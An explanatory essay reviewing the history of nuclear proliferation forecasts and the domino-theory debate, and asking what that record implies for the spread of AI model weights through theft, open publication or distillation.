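# Nuclear proliferation cascades and what their record says about the spread of AI models

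## What a nuclear cascade is, and why AI models are compared to it

A nuclear proliferation cascade is a chain of states acquiring nuclear weapons, in which each new arsenal prompts the next. Officials and scholars have feared such chains since the 1960s, often under the name "nuclear domino theory", but most of the chains they feared did not form. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, pointed out in the magazine Asterisk in 2023 that jet engines, radar and electronic computers arrived in the same decade as the bomb and spread almost everywhere, while only nine states have the bomb. People who worry about powerful artificial intelligence have used this record to ask whether a dangerous AI model might also stay with a few holders.

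Proliferation is the spread of a weapon or dangerous capability to holders who did not have it. In the nuclear literature the holders are usually states. Alex Wellerstein's encyclopedia entry *Proliferation, Nuclear* defines the term as nations acquiring nuclear weapons technology that they previously lacked. Specialists call this "horizontal" proliferation and call the growth of existing arsenals "vertical" proliferation. Cascades concern only the horizontal kind. Reactive proliferation is the narrower case in which a state starts or speeds up a weapons programme because another state has acquired the weapon or is close to it.

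A cascade needs a chain of reactions, so several states reacting to the same test do not count unless other states then react to them. South Asia comes closest to the textbook case. China tested a weapon in 1964. India, with China's bomb in mind, refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Pakistan refused because India had. India set off a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan followed with tests in 1998. If China's bomb prompted India's and India's prompted Pakistan's, that is a cascade with two links. It went no further. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that other states also reacted to the Chinese test, although only India built an arsenal in response.

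### The states that have the bomb and the states that could

Nine states hold nuclear weapons in 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The table also includes South Africa, the only state that built its own nuclear weapons and then gave them all up.

| State | First test, or first weapon where no test is on record | Estimated warheads, January 2026 |
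|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 5,042 |
| Soviet Union, now Russia | 1949 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | 620 |
| Israel | first weapon in the 1960s | 90 |
| India | 1974 | 190 |
| South Africa | weapons by the 1980s | none |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 |

A test date is only a rough guide to when a state had a usable weapon. India called its 1974 explosion peaceful. Pakistan probably had weapons well before 1998, according to Wellerstein. Israel has never confirmed that it has any, though Robichaud dates its first bomb to 1967. South Africa had six warheads and dismantled them in 1989 or the early 1990s, depending on the source. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, and all three gave them up.

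Many governments besides these ten builders considered nuclear weapons. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, reviewed the record country by country and found that 31 states had at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Fourteen of them went no further, seven launched a programme but stopped short of an arsenal, and ten ended up with weapons they could deliver. Argentina, Australia, Brazil, South Korea, Switzerland and Taiwan all did some work towards a bomb during the Cold War.

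A state has nuclear latency if it has the material, plants and skills to build a bomb fairly quickly but has not built one. It is hedging if it keeps that latency on purpose, as insurance. The two can look identical from outside. Germany and the Netherlands both have large commercial uranium enrichment plants, and whether such a plant is a hedge depends on why the government wants it. Robichaud estimates that about two dozen countries keep some latency as a hedge.

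The number of latent states depends on what one counts. *Reactive Latency* (McKinney 2019), an undergraduate thesis at Duke University, reviews earlier counts. A 1984 study by Stephen Meyer used general industrial indicators, such as steel output, nitric acid production and whether a country assembled cars or radios, and found 34 states able to make a weapon in 1982. Richard Stoll extended the series to 1992, assumed that by then anyone could buy uranium on the world market, and got 48. A later index in the same line ranked Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea in 2001, five years before North Korea's first test. McKinney therefore counts only states that have run a facility for enriching uranium or for separating plutonium from spent fuel, and finds that 31 have been latent at some time since 1941. The match with Bleek's 31 is a coincidence, since the two lists measure different things.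 McKinney also uses the term "reactive latency" for a kind of chain reaction in which a state responds to a neighbour's latent capability by acquiring its own.

### What a bomb takes, and the treaty against its spread

The measures based on cars and radios went wrong because the hard part of a bomb is the fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, which sustains the chain reaction, so an enrichment plant, today nearly always a hall of fast-spinning centrifuges, has to raise that share a great deal. Plutonium forms in uranium inside a reactor, and a chemical plant then has to separate it from the rest of the fuel. After that, a state still needs a working design, precise explosives or some other means of bringing the material together fast, and an aircraft or missile to carry the bomb. A team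 at the US Naval Postgraduate School broke the job, starting from 120 tonnes of uranium concentrate, into 196 tasks. McKinney reports that the team put the earliest date for a first batch of six weapons at about six and a half years, or just under five in a crash programme. The political scientist Scott Sagan objected that these estimates lean on American experience and ignore any secret head start. Know-how is a smaller obstacle than material. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, gave Moscow a fairly complete picture of what had worked, but Wellerstein writes that the pace of the first Soviet bomb was still limited mainly by raw materials.

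The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It lets the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons, but they promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and not to help others get such weapons. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, provided they open their peaceful nuclear sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which grew out of a 1950s American programme for sharing that technology. The agency's inspections and accounting of nuclear material are called safeguards. Fear of domino effects contributed a good deal to the treaty. Miller (2015) finds that while officials in Washington thought these effects were weak, they leaned towards sharing nuclear weapons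 with selected allies and would not accept a ban that applied to everyone. The NPT now has 191 signatories. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined and then left. In 2026 the treaty's members failed to agree on a final document at their review conference for the third time in a row, IPS Noticias reported.

### How a model's ability reaches new holders

AI entered this discussion mainly through proposals for an inspection body like the IAEA. In May 2023 the founders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like it for efforts to build superintelligence. The same month, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Robichaud, who cites both, thought the IAEA was a poor model for AI at the time. Nuclear inspectors know what a safe reactor looks like and which activities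 lead towards a bomb, but in 2023 there was no such agreement about AI. Nuclear safeguards also depend on separating military from peaceful uses, which would help less with AI because many of the people worried about it are just as worried about civilian systems.

A modern AI model is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation with a huge quantity of adjustable numbers called model weights. Developers set the weights through training. They run large amounts of text or other data through the network, and a program measures how far each prediction misses and adjusts the weights to make the next miss a little smaller, over and over. The result is a file. Running the finished model, with its weights fixed, is called inference. The model takes a question and predicts an answer, usually a piece of a word at a time. Anyone with the file and enough suitable computers can run the model without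 having trained it.

One training run takes far more computation than one inference, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. When they wrote, the computation to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) often cost tens of millions of dollars. Yet most AI computing goes into inference, because so many people use the finished models. Sastry and colleagues also note that later adjustments, such as fine-tuning a model on new examples, usually take much less computation than the original training. So a new holder of the weights can alter the model with fairly little computation, as well as run it.

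There are three routes by which a model's ability can reach people who did not train it:

- Theft or leak of the weights. A company that sells access to a model normally keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers only send questions and receive answers. An intruder or a disloyal employee can copy the file out. The company still has its model afterwards and may not notice the loss.
- Publication. Some developers post their weights for anyone to download, and people call such models open-weight. Nobody has to break in. The developer also cannot call the copies back if the model turns out to be more dangerous than it looked.
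- Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers do this with their own models to get smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and an outsider can do it to a rival's model by putting a great many questions to it and training on the answers. The outsider never sees the weights, needs computers for training as well as for inference, and gets only part of the original's ability.

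A rival laboratory can also train a comparable model from scratch, as a state can build its own bomb starting from uranium ore. This is ordinary competition, and it costs about as much as the first model did. The three routes matter because they let the newcomer avoid most of that cost.

A stolen model has no exact nuclear counterpart. Sastry and colleagues compare computing power with uranium. The specialised chips used for training are physical goods that governments can count and withhold, and only a few companies can make them, whereas anyone who has a trained model can share it and still have it. In this comparison, training corresponds to enrichment and the model's weights correspond to enriched uranium, except that the weights can be copied. A stolen bomb design is also easy to copy, but the thief still needs uranium to build a bomb. A stolen model is easy to copy, like the design,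 but it already has most of the value of the finished product, and the thief needs only chips to run it.

Stolen nuclear technology did once spread from holder to holder. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist at a Dutch enrichment facility, learned how its centrifuges worked and took blueprints home, where he built up the enrichment plants for Pakistan's bomb. From the early 1990s he secretly sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, so one leak reached four countries in about twenty years. Pakistan got a weapon. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, Iran is not among the nine nuclear-armed states, and North Korea, according to Wellerstein, relied mainly on plutonium for its own bomb. Khan's buyers still had to spend years building and running enrichment plants while inspectors and foreign intelligence services looked for them, whereas a buyer of stolen model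 weights would have to find a data centre.

If someone stole the weights of one frontier model, would the nuclear record give any reason to expect that the model would not spread from the thief to others? A nuclear cascade depends on decisions, because each government has to want the bomb enough to spend years and a great deal of money on it. Copies of a model could spread without one holder reacting to another, because someone sells them or fails to guard them. They could also spread as in a nuclear cascade, with one state taking a model because a rival has one. A restraint that worked on governments' motives might slow the second kind of spread without affecting the first.

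The answer also depends on why the nuclear chains broke, which specialists dispute. Robichaud holds that the great majority of governments weighed costs and benefits and decided against the bomb, influenced by alliances, export controls and the threat of sanctions. Many scholars had by then gone further and dropped the domino theory altogether. Miller thinks they went too far. He argues that some states did feel pressure to follow China, and that the United States saw the danger and worked to stop them. If that pressure was weak, the nuclear case offers little comfort about AI, which governments and companies are eager to have. The case is more encouraging if the pressure was strong and determined governments held it back, provided that those governments can find something in AI to control, as they once controlled uranium.

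## What was predicted and what happened, 1946 to 2026

In 1946, American intelligence made its first forecast of another country's bomb, expecting the Soviet Union to have one between 1950 and 1953. By 1948 analysts had settled on mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. A report in August 1949 repeated those dates. Five days later the Soviet Union tested its bomb, almost four years before the probable date and most of a year before the earliest one.

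Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, collected this forecast and dozens like it for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He drew them from declassified American documents and independent experts' publications in English, and compared them with what happened. The study includes no Soviet or Chinese forecasters. For the years after 1991 he had to rely mainly on the independent experts, because most American estimates from that period were still secret. He described the forecasts' accuracy without calculating a score, but for any forecast that named countries, the number of those countries that later built a weapon gives a rough one.

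### The search for the next nuclear state

From 1957, American intelligence agencies regularly assessed which state might be the next to get the bomb, which they called the "Nth country". In their joint National Intelligence Estimate that year, they judged that Canada, France and Sweden could each make weapons within ten years without outside help, though Canada seemed the least inclined to. They ranked China, Israel and Australia last, as countries that would need major foreign help to make even one weapon by 1967. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and Israel had one by about 1967. Canada and Sweden never built one.

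Estimates of China's progress swung back and forth. In 1960 the agencies expected a Chinese test between 1962 and 1964, which proved right. Two years later they thought a slowdown in Soviet aid and technical trouble could delay the test until several years after 1963. By July 1963 they admitted that the programme was far more ambitious than they had believed. They also expected the first device to use plutonium, but it used highly enriched uranium, which the CIA had not expected China to have before 1966 and thought more likely in 1968 or 1969.

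Independent experts were more pessimistic. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in a pamphlet of March 1960 that every country physically able to build the bomb had so far done so. The same year the National Planning Association, an American research body, ranked countries by technical and industrial indices and concluded that twelve could make two to four plutonium weapons within five years: Belgium, Canada, China, Czechoslovakia, France, East Germany, West Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Sweden and Switzerland. France and China had tested weapons by 1965 and India followed in 1974, but the other nine never built one. The association listed another fourteen countries as lacking either the engineers or the money, and one of them, South Africa, later built weapons. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were in none of its groups.

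The British writers Leonard Beaton and John Maddox took a calmer view in 1962. They argued that India, Sweden, Israel and Canada could all make the bomb but had chosen not to, and they expected this to continue. By their dating, Canada had been able to build one since 1957, so Healey's rule was already false when he wrote it. Beaton and Maddox turned out to be right about Sweden and Canada but wrong about India and Israel.

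### McNamara's eight and Kennedy's twenty-five

On 12 February 1963 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, told President Kennedy in a memorandum that at least eight new nuclear powers might emerge within a decade. He thought many more might follow, because the cost of making the weapons would fall "by a factor of 2 to 5". At a press conference on 21 March, Kennedy gave a figure of 15 to 25 new nuclear states by the 1970s. Between then and the end of the 1970s, three countries became nuclear powers (China, Israel and India), or four if South Africa built its first weapon that early.

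McNamara's forecast is the easier one to score, because he named the countries and also rated how much each of them wanted the bomb.

| State | Motive, as McNamara rated it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| China | high | tested in 1964 |
| Israel | moderate to high | first weapon in the 1960s |
| West Germany | moderate | no weapon |
| India | low or unclear | tested in 1974 |
| South Africa | low or unclear | weapons by the 1980s, since dismantled |
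| Sweden | low or unclear | no weapon |
| Australia | low or unclear | no weapon |
| Japan | low or unclear | no weapon |

Four of the eight eventually built weapons, but only China and Israel did so within McNamara's ten years. India was a little over a year late. He had expected at least eight newcomers by 1973 and there were two, so a prediction of none would have been closer. His list also left out Pakistan and North Korea, which both built weapons later.

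McNamara's ratings of motive proved much more accurate than the list. The two listed countries he rated as most motivated were the only two that built weapons within the forecast period, and none of the five with low or unclear motives did. He also rated Egypt, which was not among the eight, as moderate to high, but it gave up. Kennedy left the ratings out when he spoke to the press, and Yusuf thinks this heightened the fears of independent experts.

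### After China's test

After a poor country built a bomb, forecasters shifted their attention from industrial states to developing countries. In 1965 the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, a panel of advisers to President Johnson led by Roswell Gilpatric, warned that other countries were unlikely to abstain from nuclear weapons indefinitely if the superpowers kept up their arms race. It added that a major American effort could halt or slow the spread. The arms race continued for another twenty years, yet most countries abstained. Washington did make an effort, so the committee may have been right on the second point. Warnings like this are hard to score because a government that heeds one can keep it from coming true.

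In their 1966 estimate, American intelligence agencies named India as the only country in a position to go nuclear over the next several years. They put Pakistan, South Africa and Egypt further behind and dependent on outside help. India, Pakistan and South Africa went on to build weapons. Yusuf counts the India forecast as correct, though by Robichaud's dating Israel had its first bomb only a year later. Beaton, whose forecast four years earlier had been calm, thought in 1966 that eight more states could acquire nuclear weapons between 1975 and 1985, and that there might be 32 nuclear states by 1995. Yusuf lists 24 countries that Beaton expected to go nuclear between 1975 and 1995, of which only Pakistan and South Africa did. The others included Finland, Austria, Greece and Mexico.

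India's test in 1974 set off another round of predictions. In December 1975 the CIA listed ten further countries with the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear explosives: Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain. It was so pessimistic that it thought the most realistic policy was to "delay and space out successive nuclear debuts". Only two of the ten, Pakistan and South Africa, built weapons. The list was much better at predicting which countries would try, since Taiwan, South Korea, Argentina, Brazil and Libya all did some work towards a bomb. North Korea was again missing from the list.

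By then forecasters were also drawing up chains of proliferation. In 1977 the analysts Lewis Dunn and William Overholt set out five. One ran from India and Pakistan through Iran and the Arab states to Israel, Brazil and Argentina, and another from Japan through Indonesia and Australia to West Germany, Italy and Spain. Almost fifty years later, the only new nuclear weapons in any of the five are Pakistan's. By 1982 Dunn had narrowed his forecast. He thought further weapons likely in the Middle East, South Asia and South Africa, and expected Japan, Brazil and Argentina not to build them. He was right about all of these except the Middle East, where Israel is still the only country with nuclear weapons.

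After the Cold War the lists became shorter and the warnings more urgent. In February 2003 the CIA's director, George Tenet, told a Senate committee that the domino theory of the new century "may well be nuclear". In 2004 a United Nations high-level panel warned that the erosion of the non-proliferation system "could become irreversible and result in a cascade of proliferation". The only country to test a first weapon since then is North Korea, which did so in 2006 after leaving the NPT. The panel gave no date, so one can always say that the point of no return is still ahead. The American scholar Mitchell Reiss did give one, writing in 2004 that within ten years there might be more declared nuclear states, more undeclared ones and more countries working on a bomb than ever before. By 2014 there was one more declared state, North Korea.

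Most of the chains of proliferation that analysts predicted in these years began with either North Korea or Iran. They expected North Korea to push South Korea, Japan and perhaps Taiwan into building nuclear weapons, but twenty years after North Korea's first test none of them has. They expected an Iranian weapon to lead Saudi Arabia, Syria, Turkey and Egypt to build their own. Iran has not built one, so that forecast hasn't failed in the same way.

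### What the forecasters got wrong

Yusuf concludes that forecasters nearly always predicted too many nuclear states, and that independent experts overestimated by more than intelligence agencies did. The gap was widest before China's first nuclear test in 1964, after which he finds the agencies were about as pessimistic as the independent experts.

Yusuf also finds that every country that built a weapon had been on at least one list of suspects. This is limited evidence of good forecasting, since it's easy to include the real builders if the list is long enough. Of the forecasts from the 1960s and 1970s that named countries, the two shortest lists were the most accurate. The 1966 estimate got three out of four countries right and McNamara got four out of eight, compared with two out of ten for the CIA in 1975 and two out of 24 for Beaton. North Korea became a regular suspect only after the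 Cold War.

Forecasts of when countries would get the bomb were wrong in both directions. The Soviet Union tested years earlier than predicted, and China and Israel got the bomb sooner than American intelligence agencies had thought possible in 1957. India first tested later than those agencies had expected, and then its 1998 tests surprised almost everyone. Most of the other countries expected to build a bomb never did. This pattern makes sense if forecasters were estimating how long an average country would take. A government that made the bomb its top priority, as Stalin's did, would finish before the forecast date, while one that merely had the ability to build it would still not have one by then.

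Yusuf finds no sign that officials distorted the intelligence to suit policy, so the errors appear to have been honest. But analysts did react to events, and each new nuclear test changed which countries they worried about. They also overestimated the Soviet arsenal, most famously in 1957, when they expected up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961. The actual number was four. Yusuf also finds that outside help mattered a great deal in the long run. The superpowers restrained some countries with security guarantees and threats and supplied others with material and technology. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea later became suppliers too.

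The main error was to treat the ability to build nuclear weapons as a sign of intent. The National Planning Association asked which countries had the industry and the engineers, as did many people who worried about the results. By that measure Sweden and Switzerland were obvious candidates and China was a doubtful one. Yusuf writes that China's test exposed the mistake, but many officials had already seen it. The June 1963 intelligence estimate, *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, was meant to cover "the capabilities and intentions" of further countries. Rostow (1964), in *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation*, a State Department memorandum from the month after the Chinese test, called the decision to build "a complex politico-military calculus". He wanted Washington to find out which factors shaped that calculus in each capital and to act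 on them directly. But while a government can count another country's reactors and engineers, the other government's intentions are secret, may be unsettled, and can change with an election or a coup.

A country can't build a bomb without fissile material, so a list of capable countries is a fair guide to which ones might build one, though it gives little idea of how many will. Counting capable actors might mislead less for AI, because demand is much wider and the number able to run a stolen model would be closer to the number that would run one.

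### Is "proliferation" the wrong word?

Benoît Pelopidas, a French political scientist, thinks the trouble starts with the word "proliferation". *The Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas 2011) traces its nuclear use to the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who borrowed it from biology in April 1961. Cells proliferate by dividing, without anyone deciding anything, and people have linked the word with cancer since the early twentieth century. Pelopidas argues that the metaphor led experts to see the spread of nuclear weapons as a disease, to assume that countries able to build them would do so, and to expect each new arsenal to set off another.

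He then checks each assumption against the record. Even on the most pessimistic count, only 39 states, about a fifth of the UN's members, ever engaged in nuclear activity that could be relevant to a bomb. Of the states that wanted one, 28 gave up and ten succeeded. (Bleek's figure of 31 states that explored a programme comes from a different count.) The number of states with nuclear weapons has also fallen at times. In 1991 ten states had them on their soil, counting South Africa and the three former Soviet republics but not India, because it had called its test peaceful. Five years later there were six. He cites Egypt as evidence against the chain reaction. It started a programme in the 1950s, when little was known about Israel's, and dropped it around 1970, when Israel's was better known and Egypt's own position was worse.

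One of his arguments is weak. More states gave up after acquiring a research reactor than before, and he infers that a reactor doesn't make a bomb more likely. The number of states that gave up can't establish this without a comparison between the share of reactor owners that went on to build a bomb and the share among countries that had no reactor.

Pelopidas is more convincing on how experts remember surprises. He says they remember the countries that got the bomb unexpectedly and forget the larger number that unexpectedly gave up. When South Africa's president announced in March 1993 that the country had dismantled its arsenal, intelligence agencies stayed suspicious long after inspectors had finished. When American forces found no nuclear weapons in Iraq in 2003, experts first suggested that someone had moved the weapons to Syria or destroyed them. Pelopidas says this habit leads governments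 to concentrate on cutting off supply and neglect why a country might want the bomb. He would go back to the older word "dissemination", though he admits this would not be a magical solution. Using "proliferation" simply to mean the arrival of new holders seems harmless enough, provided nobody takes the word as evidence that more are coming.

### Can anyone predict it?

*Divining Nuclear Intentions*, a review essay in *International Security*, argues that projections of proliferation are plentiful but rarely rest on empirical research or on any theory of why states build nuclear weapons. It makes an exception for two books, Jacques Hymans's on the psychology of leaders and Etel Solingen's on the Middle East and East Asia, and credits both with new insight into why the predictions of rapid spread failed.

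Solingen returned to the question in her chapter *Nuclear proliferation* (2018), using East Asia as a test case for failed predictions. Newer research, she writes, looks at how regimes stay in power, the influence of the global economy, international norms and institutions, and how these affect one another. She thinks this research has replaced the older accounts but doubts that a single theory able to predict proliferation is within reach. Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons in eighty years, so there are also very few cases to learn from, and most of those countries had their own peculiar reasons. Pelopidas notes that Solingen criticises the idea of a chain reaction yet occasionally fears one in Southeast Asia.

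### Forecasts that are still open

The current worry is about American allies in East Asia. Montgomery and Yoshihara (2026), in *The Washington Quarterly*, describe a looming American debate over "friendly" proliferation. Some people who want the United States to do less abroad are now willing to consider letting selected allies build nuclear weapons, which they think could benefit the country. Montgomery and Yoshihara call the case for this extremely weak, partly because its supporters overlook the difference between managed and unmanaged spread. They add that the fear of an allied bomb in the region is old and has usually centred on South Korea.

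*East Asia's Nuclear Drift*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is more about Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection and is the only country to have suffered atomic attack. The paper says that talk of developing nuclear weapons domestically and of sharing American ones has moved from the fringe into mainstream strategic debate.

These warnings are unresolved, and neither gives a date or probability that could be checked later. More talk about a bomb is weak evidence that a government will build one. In the 1970s a number of commentators treated it as certain that Japan would build a bomb unless the United States renewed its guarantee, and analysts put South Korea and Taiwan in the same group. None of the three built one. That record is a reason to doubt that South Korea or Japan will do so now, though it is a poorer guide if American guarantees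 are weaker in 2026 than they were then. Yusuf allowed about five years from decision to weapon for a chain starting in North Korea, so a South Korean decision in 2026 would mean a bomb in about 2031.

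## Does one bomb cause another?

People who fear a South Korean bomb also fear what would come after it. North Korea's arsenal would have led South Korea to build one, and South Korea's might then lead Japan to do the same. A sequence like that needs five things to happen:

1. A state gets the bomb, and its neighbours learn of it.
2. One of the neighbours feels threatened, or feels that it has lost standing.
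3. That neighbour starts a weapons programme.
4. It finishes the programme.
5. Its own neighbours go through steps 2 to 4 in turn.

A chain can easily fail even when no single step is unlikely, because it ends as soon as one step fails. Suppose, for illustration, that steps 2, 3 and 4 each had an even chance. Any given neighbour would then build a bomb one time in eight, and a chain running through two such neighbours would form one time in 64. Several worried neighbours make a first link more likely. With four of them, on the same assumptions, at least one would build a bomb about two times in five.

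Scholars disagree about where the real chains failed. The sceptics think that a new bomb seldom pushed neighbouring countries very hard, so few of them reached step 3. Miller thinks that several did reach it and that the United States stopped them before step 4.

### How a new bomb could push its neighbours

Miller (2015), in *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT*, defines a domino effect as one state's proliferation significantly raising the probability that a second state will follow. The effect can therefore be real even if the second state never proliferates, just as smoking raises the chance of cancer in people who never get it.

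Miller lists six ways one country's bomb could lead another to build its own, and several could operate at once. The familiar one is security, where a state wants a bomb to balance its rival's. A government may also want the prestige that the new nuclear state has gained. A neighbour's bomb can help officials who already wanted one win the argument at home. The new nuclear state may pass on technology, as Khan did from Pakistan. Other countries may also conclude from its success that the political penalties are bearable, and that any country with as much money and industry could manage the technical work.

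The domino theory includes so many mechanisms that apparently competing explanations may be part of it. *Divining Nuclear Intentions*, by the political scientists William Potter and Gaukhar Mukhatzhanova, praises two books that explain nuclear decisions by factors inside a country. Hymans emphasises the leader's conception of national identity, and Solingen the economic orientation of the ruling coalition. Miller argues that domestic and prestige motives are compatible with the domino theory, since a neighbour's test can settle an argument at home. He has a point, but a theory with six mechanisms is hard to refute, because almost any later programme will fit one of them.

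The theory makes one testable prediction, that some new bombs should have more effect than others. Miller expects the strongest reaction to an open test. If a state builds its bomb in secret, other governments can't be sure what it has or what it intends, and their publics have nothing to argue about. He also expects a stronger reaction when the country is poor and when its neighbours don't yet have nuclear weapons. China's 1964 test met all three conditions. Britain and France tested openly, but they were great powers and their main enemy already had the bomb. Israel has never acknowledged a test.

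### Where the chains broke

| New nuclear state | States expected to react | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1960 | West Germany, then Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands | no weapons |
| China, 1964 | India, Japan, Taiwan, Australia | India tested in 1974, the others stopped short |
| Israel, late 1960s | Egypt and other Arab states | no weapons |
| India, 1974 | Pakistan | tested in 1998 |
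| North Korea, 2006 | South Korea, Japan, Taiwan | no weapons |

The French case shows how confident some predictions were. In May 1957 CIA analysts thought it "almost certain that West Germany would follow suit" if France began to make weapons on its own. In July 1958 the American agencies jointly expected that if France and West Germany both did so, there would be "strong pressures" on Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands to join them. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann quotes both documents in a roundtable by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) on Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*. France built nuclear weapons, but West Germany, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands did not.

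John Mueller (2010), in *Atomic Obsession*, calls predicting such chains "cascadology" and thinks its record is close to worthless. He concedes that many Indians found the Chinese bomb unsettling, but says India took 35 years to respond, "perhaps the most lethargic 'cascade' in history". He is counting to India's 1998 tests and leaving out its 1974 explosion, which came ten years after China's first test. Ten years is still slow for a country racing to catch up with an enemy, but not absurdly slow, since McNamara's 1963 forecasts also covered a decade.

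Mueller is more convincing on how frightening China was. He cites the historian Francis Gavin, who argues that Mao's China alarmed people in the 1960s far more than Saddam Hussein's Iraq or any later "rogue state" could. It had more than 700 million people, had fought the United States in Korea and attacked India, and supported violent revolutionaries around the world. Mao had also said that a nuclear war with the United States was nothing to fear. China's bomb was therefore the one most likely to prompt neighbouring countries to build their own, but only one of them did.

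Part of the reason may be that the bomb changed less than people expected. President Kennedy was convinced that China would dominate Southeast Asia as soon as it had one. Robert Johnson of the State Department wrote in internal reports that a Chinese bomb would not alter the real balance of power in Asia for the indefinite future, and that China would avoid rash military action and nuclear blackmail. Mueller thinks events proved Johnson right. If a new nuclear state behaves much as it did before, its neighbours have less reason to go from step 2 to step 3.

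The sceptics' best-known case is Israel. In 2010 the analyst Johan Bergenäs wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that although rivals surround Israel, its bomb led to no regional chain reaction, nor even a nuclear race between two countries. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, in *Sell Your Dominoes Someplace Else, We’re All Stocked Up Here* (2010), reprinted the passage with approval. Mueller makes the same point. It is a strong one, but there are three reasons not to rely on it too heavily.

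Israel kept quiet about its bomb, so Miller's theory predicts a weaker reaction in the Middle East than in Asia. The sceptics also count only finished bombs. Iraq and Libya both tried to get nuclear weapons later, though Israel may not have been the reason. And Egypt might have needed Soviet help, which Kennedy worried it would seek in response to Israel's reactor. Andrew Coe, another contributor to the roundtable, argues from his work with Jane Vaynman that by the later 1960s the two superpowers were colluding to keep the bomb from each other's allies and their own. If so, the Soviet Union, Egypt's main patron, had its own reasons to refuse.

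North Korea's 2006 test is a harder case for Miller. It was an open test by a poor country, and South Korea, its main rival, had no bomb. *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (Ladha 2017) finds that between 1961 and 1979 Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each went some way towards nuclear weapons despite an American security guarantee. So the theory would lead one to expect at least a start, yet none of the three has a bomb. One can still answer that the American guarantee held them back, and answers like this make the argument hard to settle.

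The Brookings book in which Mitchell Reiss gave his 2004 warning unexpectedly supports the sceptics. Mueller notes that its contributors studied, one by one, eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons: Egypt, Germany, Japan, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Syria, Taiwan and Turkey. Although the opening chapter announced a new nuclear age, the closing chapter concluded that the world was almost certainly not at a tipping point and did not appear to be close to one.

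Potter and Mukhatzhanova, like Pelopidas, object to the metaphors. In a passage that Mueller quotes, they call talk of cascades, dominoes and tipping points "inappropriate and misleading" because it implies a way of making nuclear decisions and a speed of spread that they think unlikely. Potter says he once shared the fear of cascades.

### What Miller found after China's test

In *Nuclear Dominoes: A Self-Defeating Prophecy?* (2014), his answer to the sceptics, Miller argued that American officials' forecast of a chain reaction turned out false partly because they believed it and acted to prevent one.

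The evidence comes from four countries. *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014), a post on Andrew Sullivan's blog The Dish, quotes Miller's summary of the research, in which he wrote that India, Japan, Taiwan and Australia "all began moving toward developing a nuclear arsenal" after the Chinese test. It also quotes his view that American efforts were important in preventing Japan, Taiwan and Australia from following through. Taiwan is the clearest case of these three, since it began a weapons programme in 1967, three years after the test, according to the Nautilus Institute. "Moving toward" is a looser standard than starting a programme and could cover anything from a secret study to a half-built plant. A stricter standard would probably give a shorter list.

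In 1963 American intelligence analysts judged that India probably would not start a nuclear weapons programme if China tested a device. In 1964, soon after China had tested one, they put the chances that India would seek nuclear weapons at "better than even". Miller uses the two estimates to show that fear of a domino effect rose in Washington. Forecasters of the period usually expected far too many countries to build bombs, yet a year before China's test they failed to predict India's response, the one reaction that did produce a bomb.

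Julia Macdonald, who also reviewed the book for the roundtable, found the change curious, because the analysts had been considering this event for some time. Miller suggests that they may have looked harder after the test, or may have picked up early signs of a reaction, such as the debate about a bomb that began in India shortly afterwards. The later estimate is evidence of real pressure on India if the analysts were responding to such signs, but it mostly reflects their own increased attention if they were only looking harder.

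### What Miller's reviewers disputed

The reviewers mostly accepted that American pressure had worked, but they had more doubts about domino effects. Coe pointed out that by the mid-1970s six states had followed the United States in getting the bomb, and Washington still managed to stop most of the others. He argued that domino effects must therefore be modest, and that the United States could have let a few friends have the bomb and still stopped the rest. He thinks it did not because the Soviet Union would have armed its own friends in return. Miller's reply does not answer Coe's argument about domino effects. The argument does limit the theory, since the push towards the bomb can't have been stronger than the United States was able to resist. But it relies on what happened despite American resistance, so it is weak evidence of how strong the push would have been without that resistance.

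Coe also thinks Washington may have drawn a different lesson from the tests. China's test showed that a country without much industry could build a bomb, and India's showed that exports for peaceful purposes could end up in one. An official who concluded this would want tighter rules even if he expected no chain reaction. Much of what Washington did next fits this reading. The NPT extended to poor countries the limits that America's allies already accepted, and the new club of nuclear exporters restricted trade in peaceful technology.

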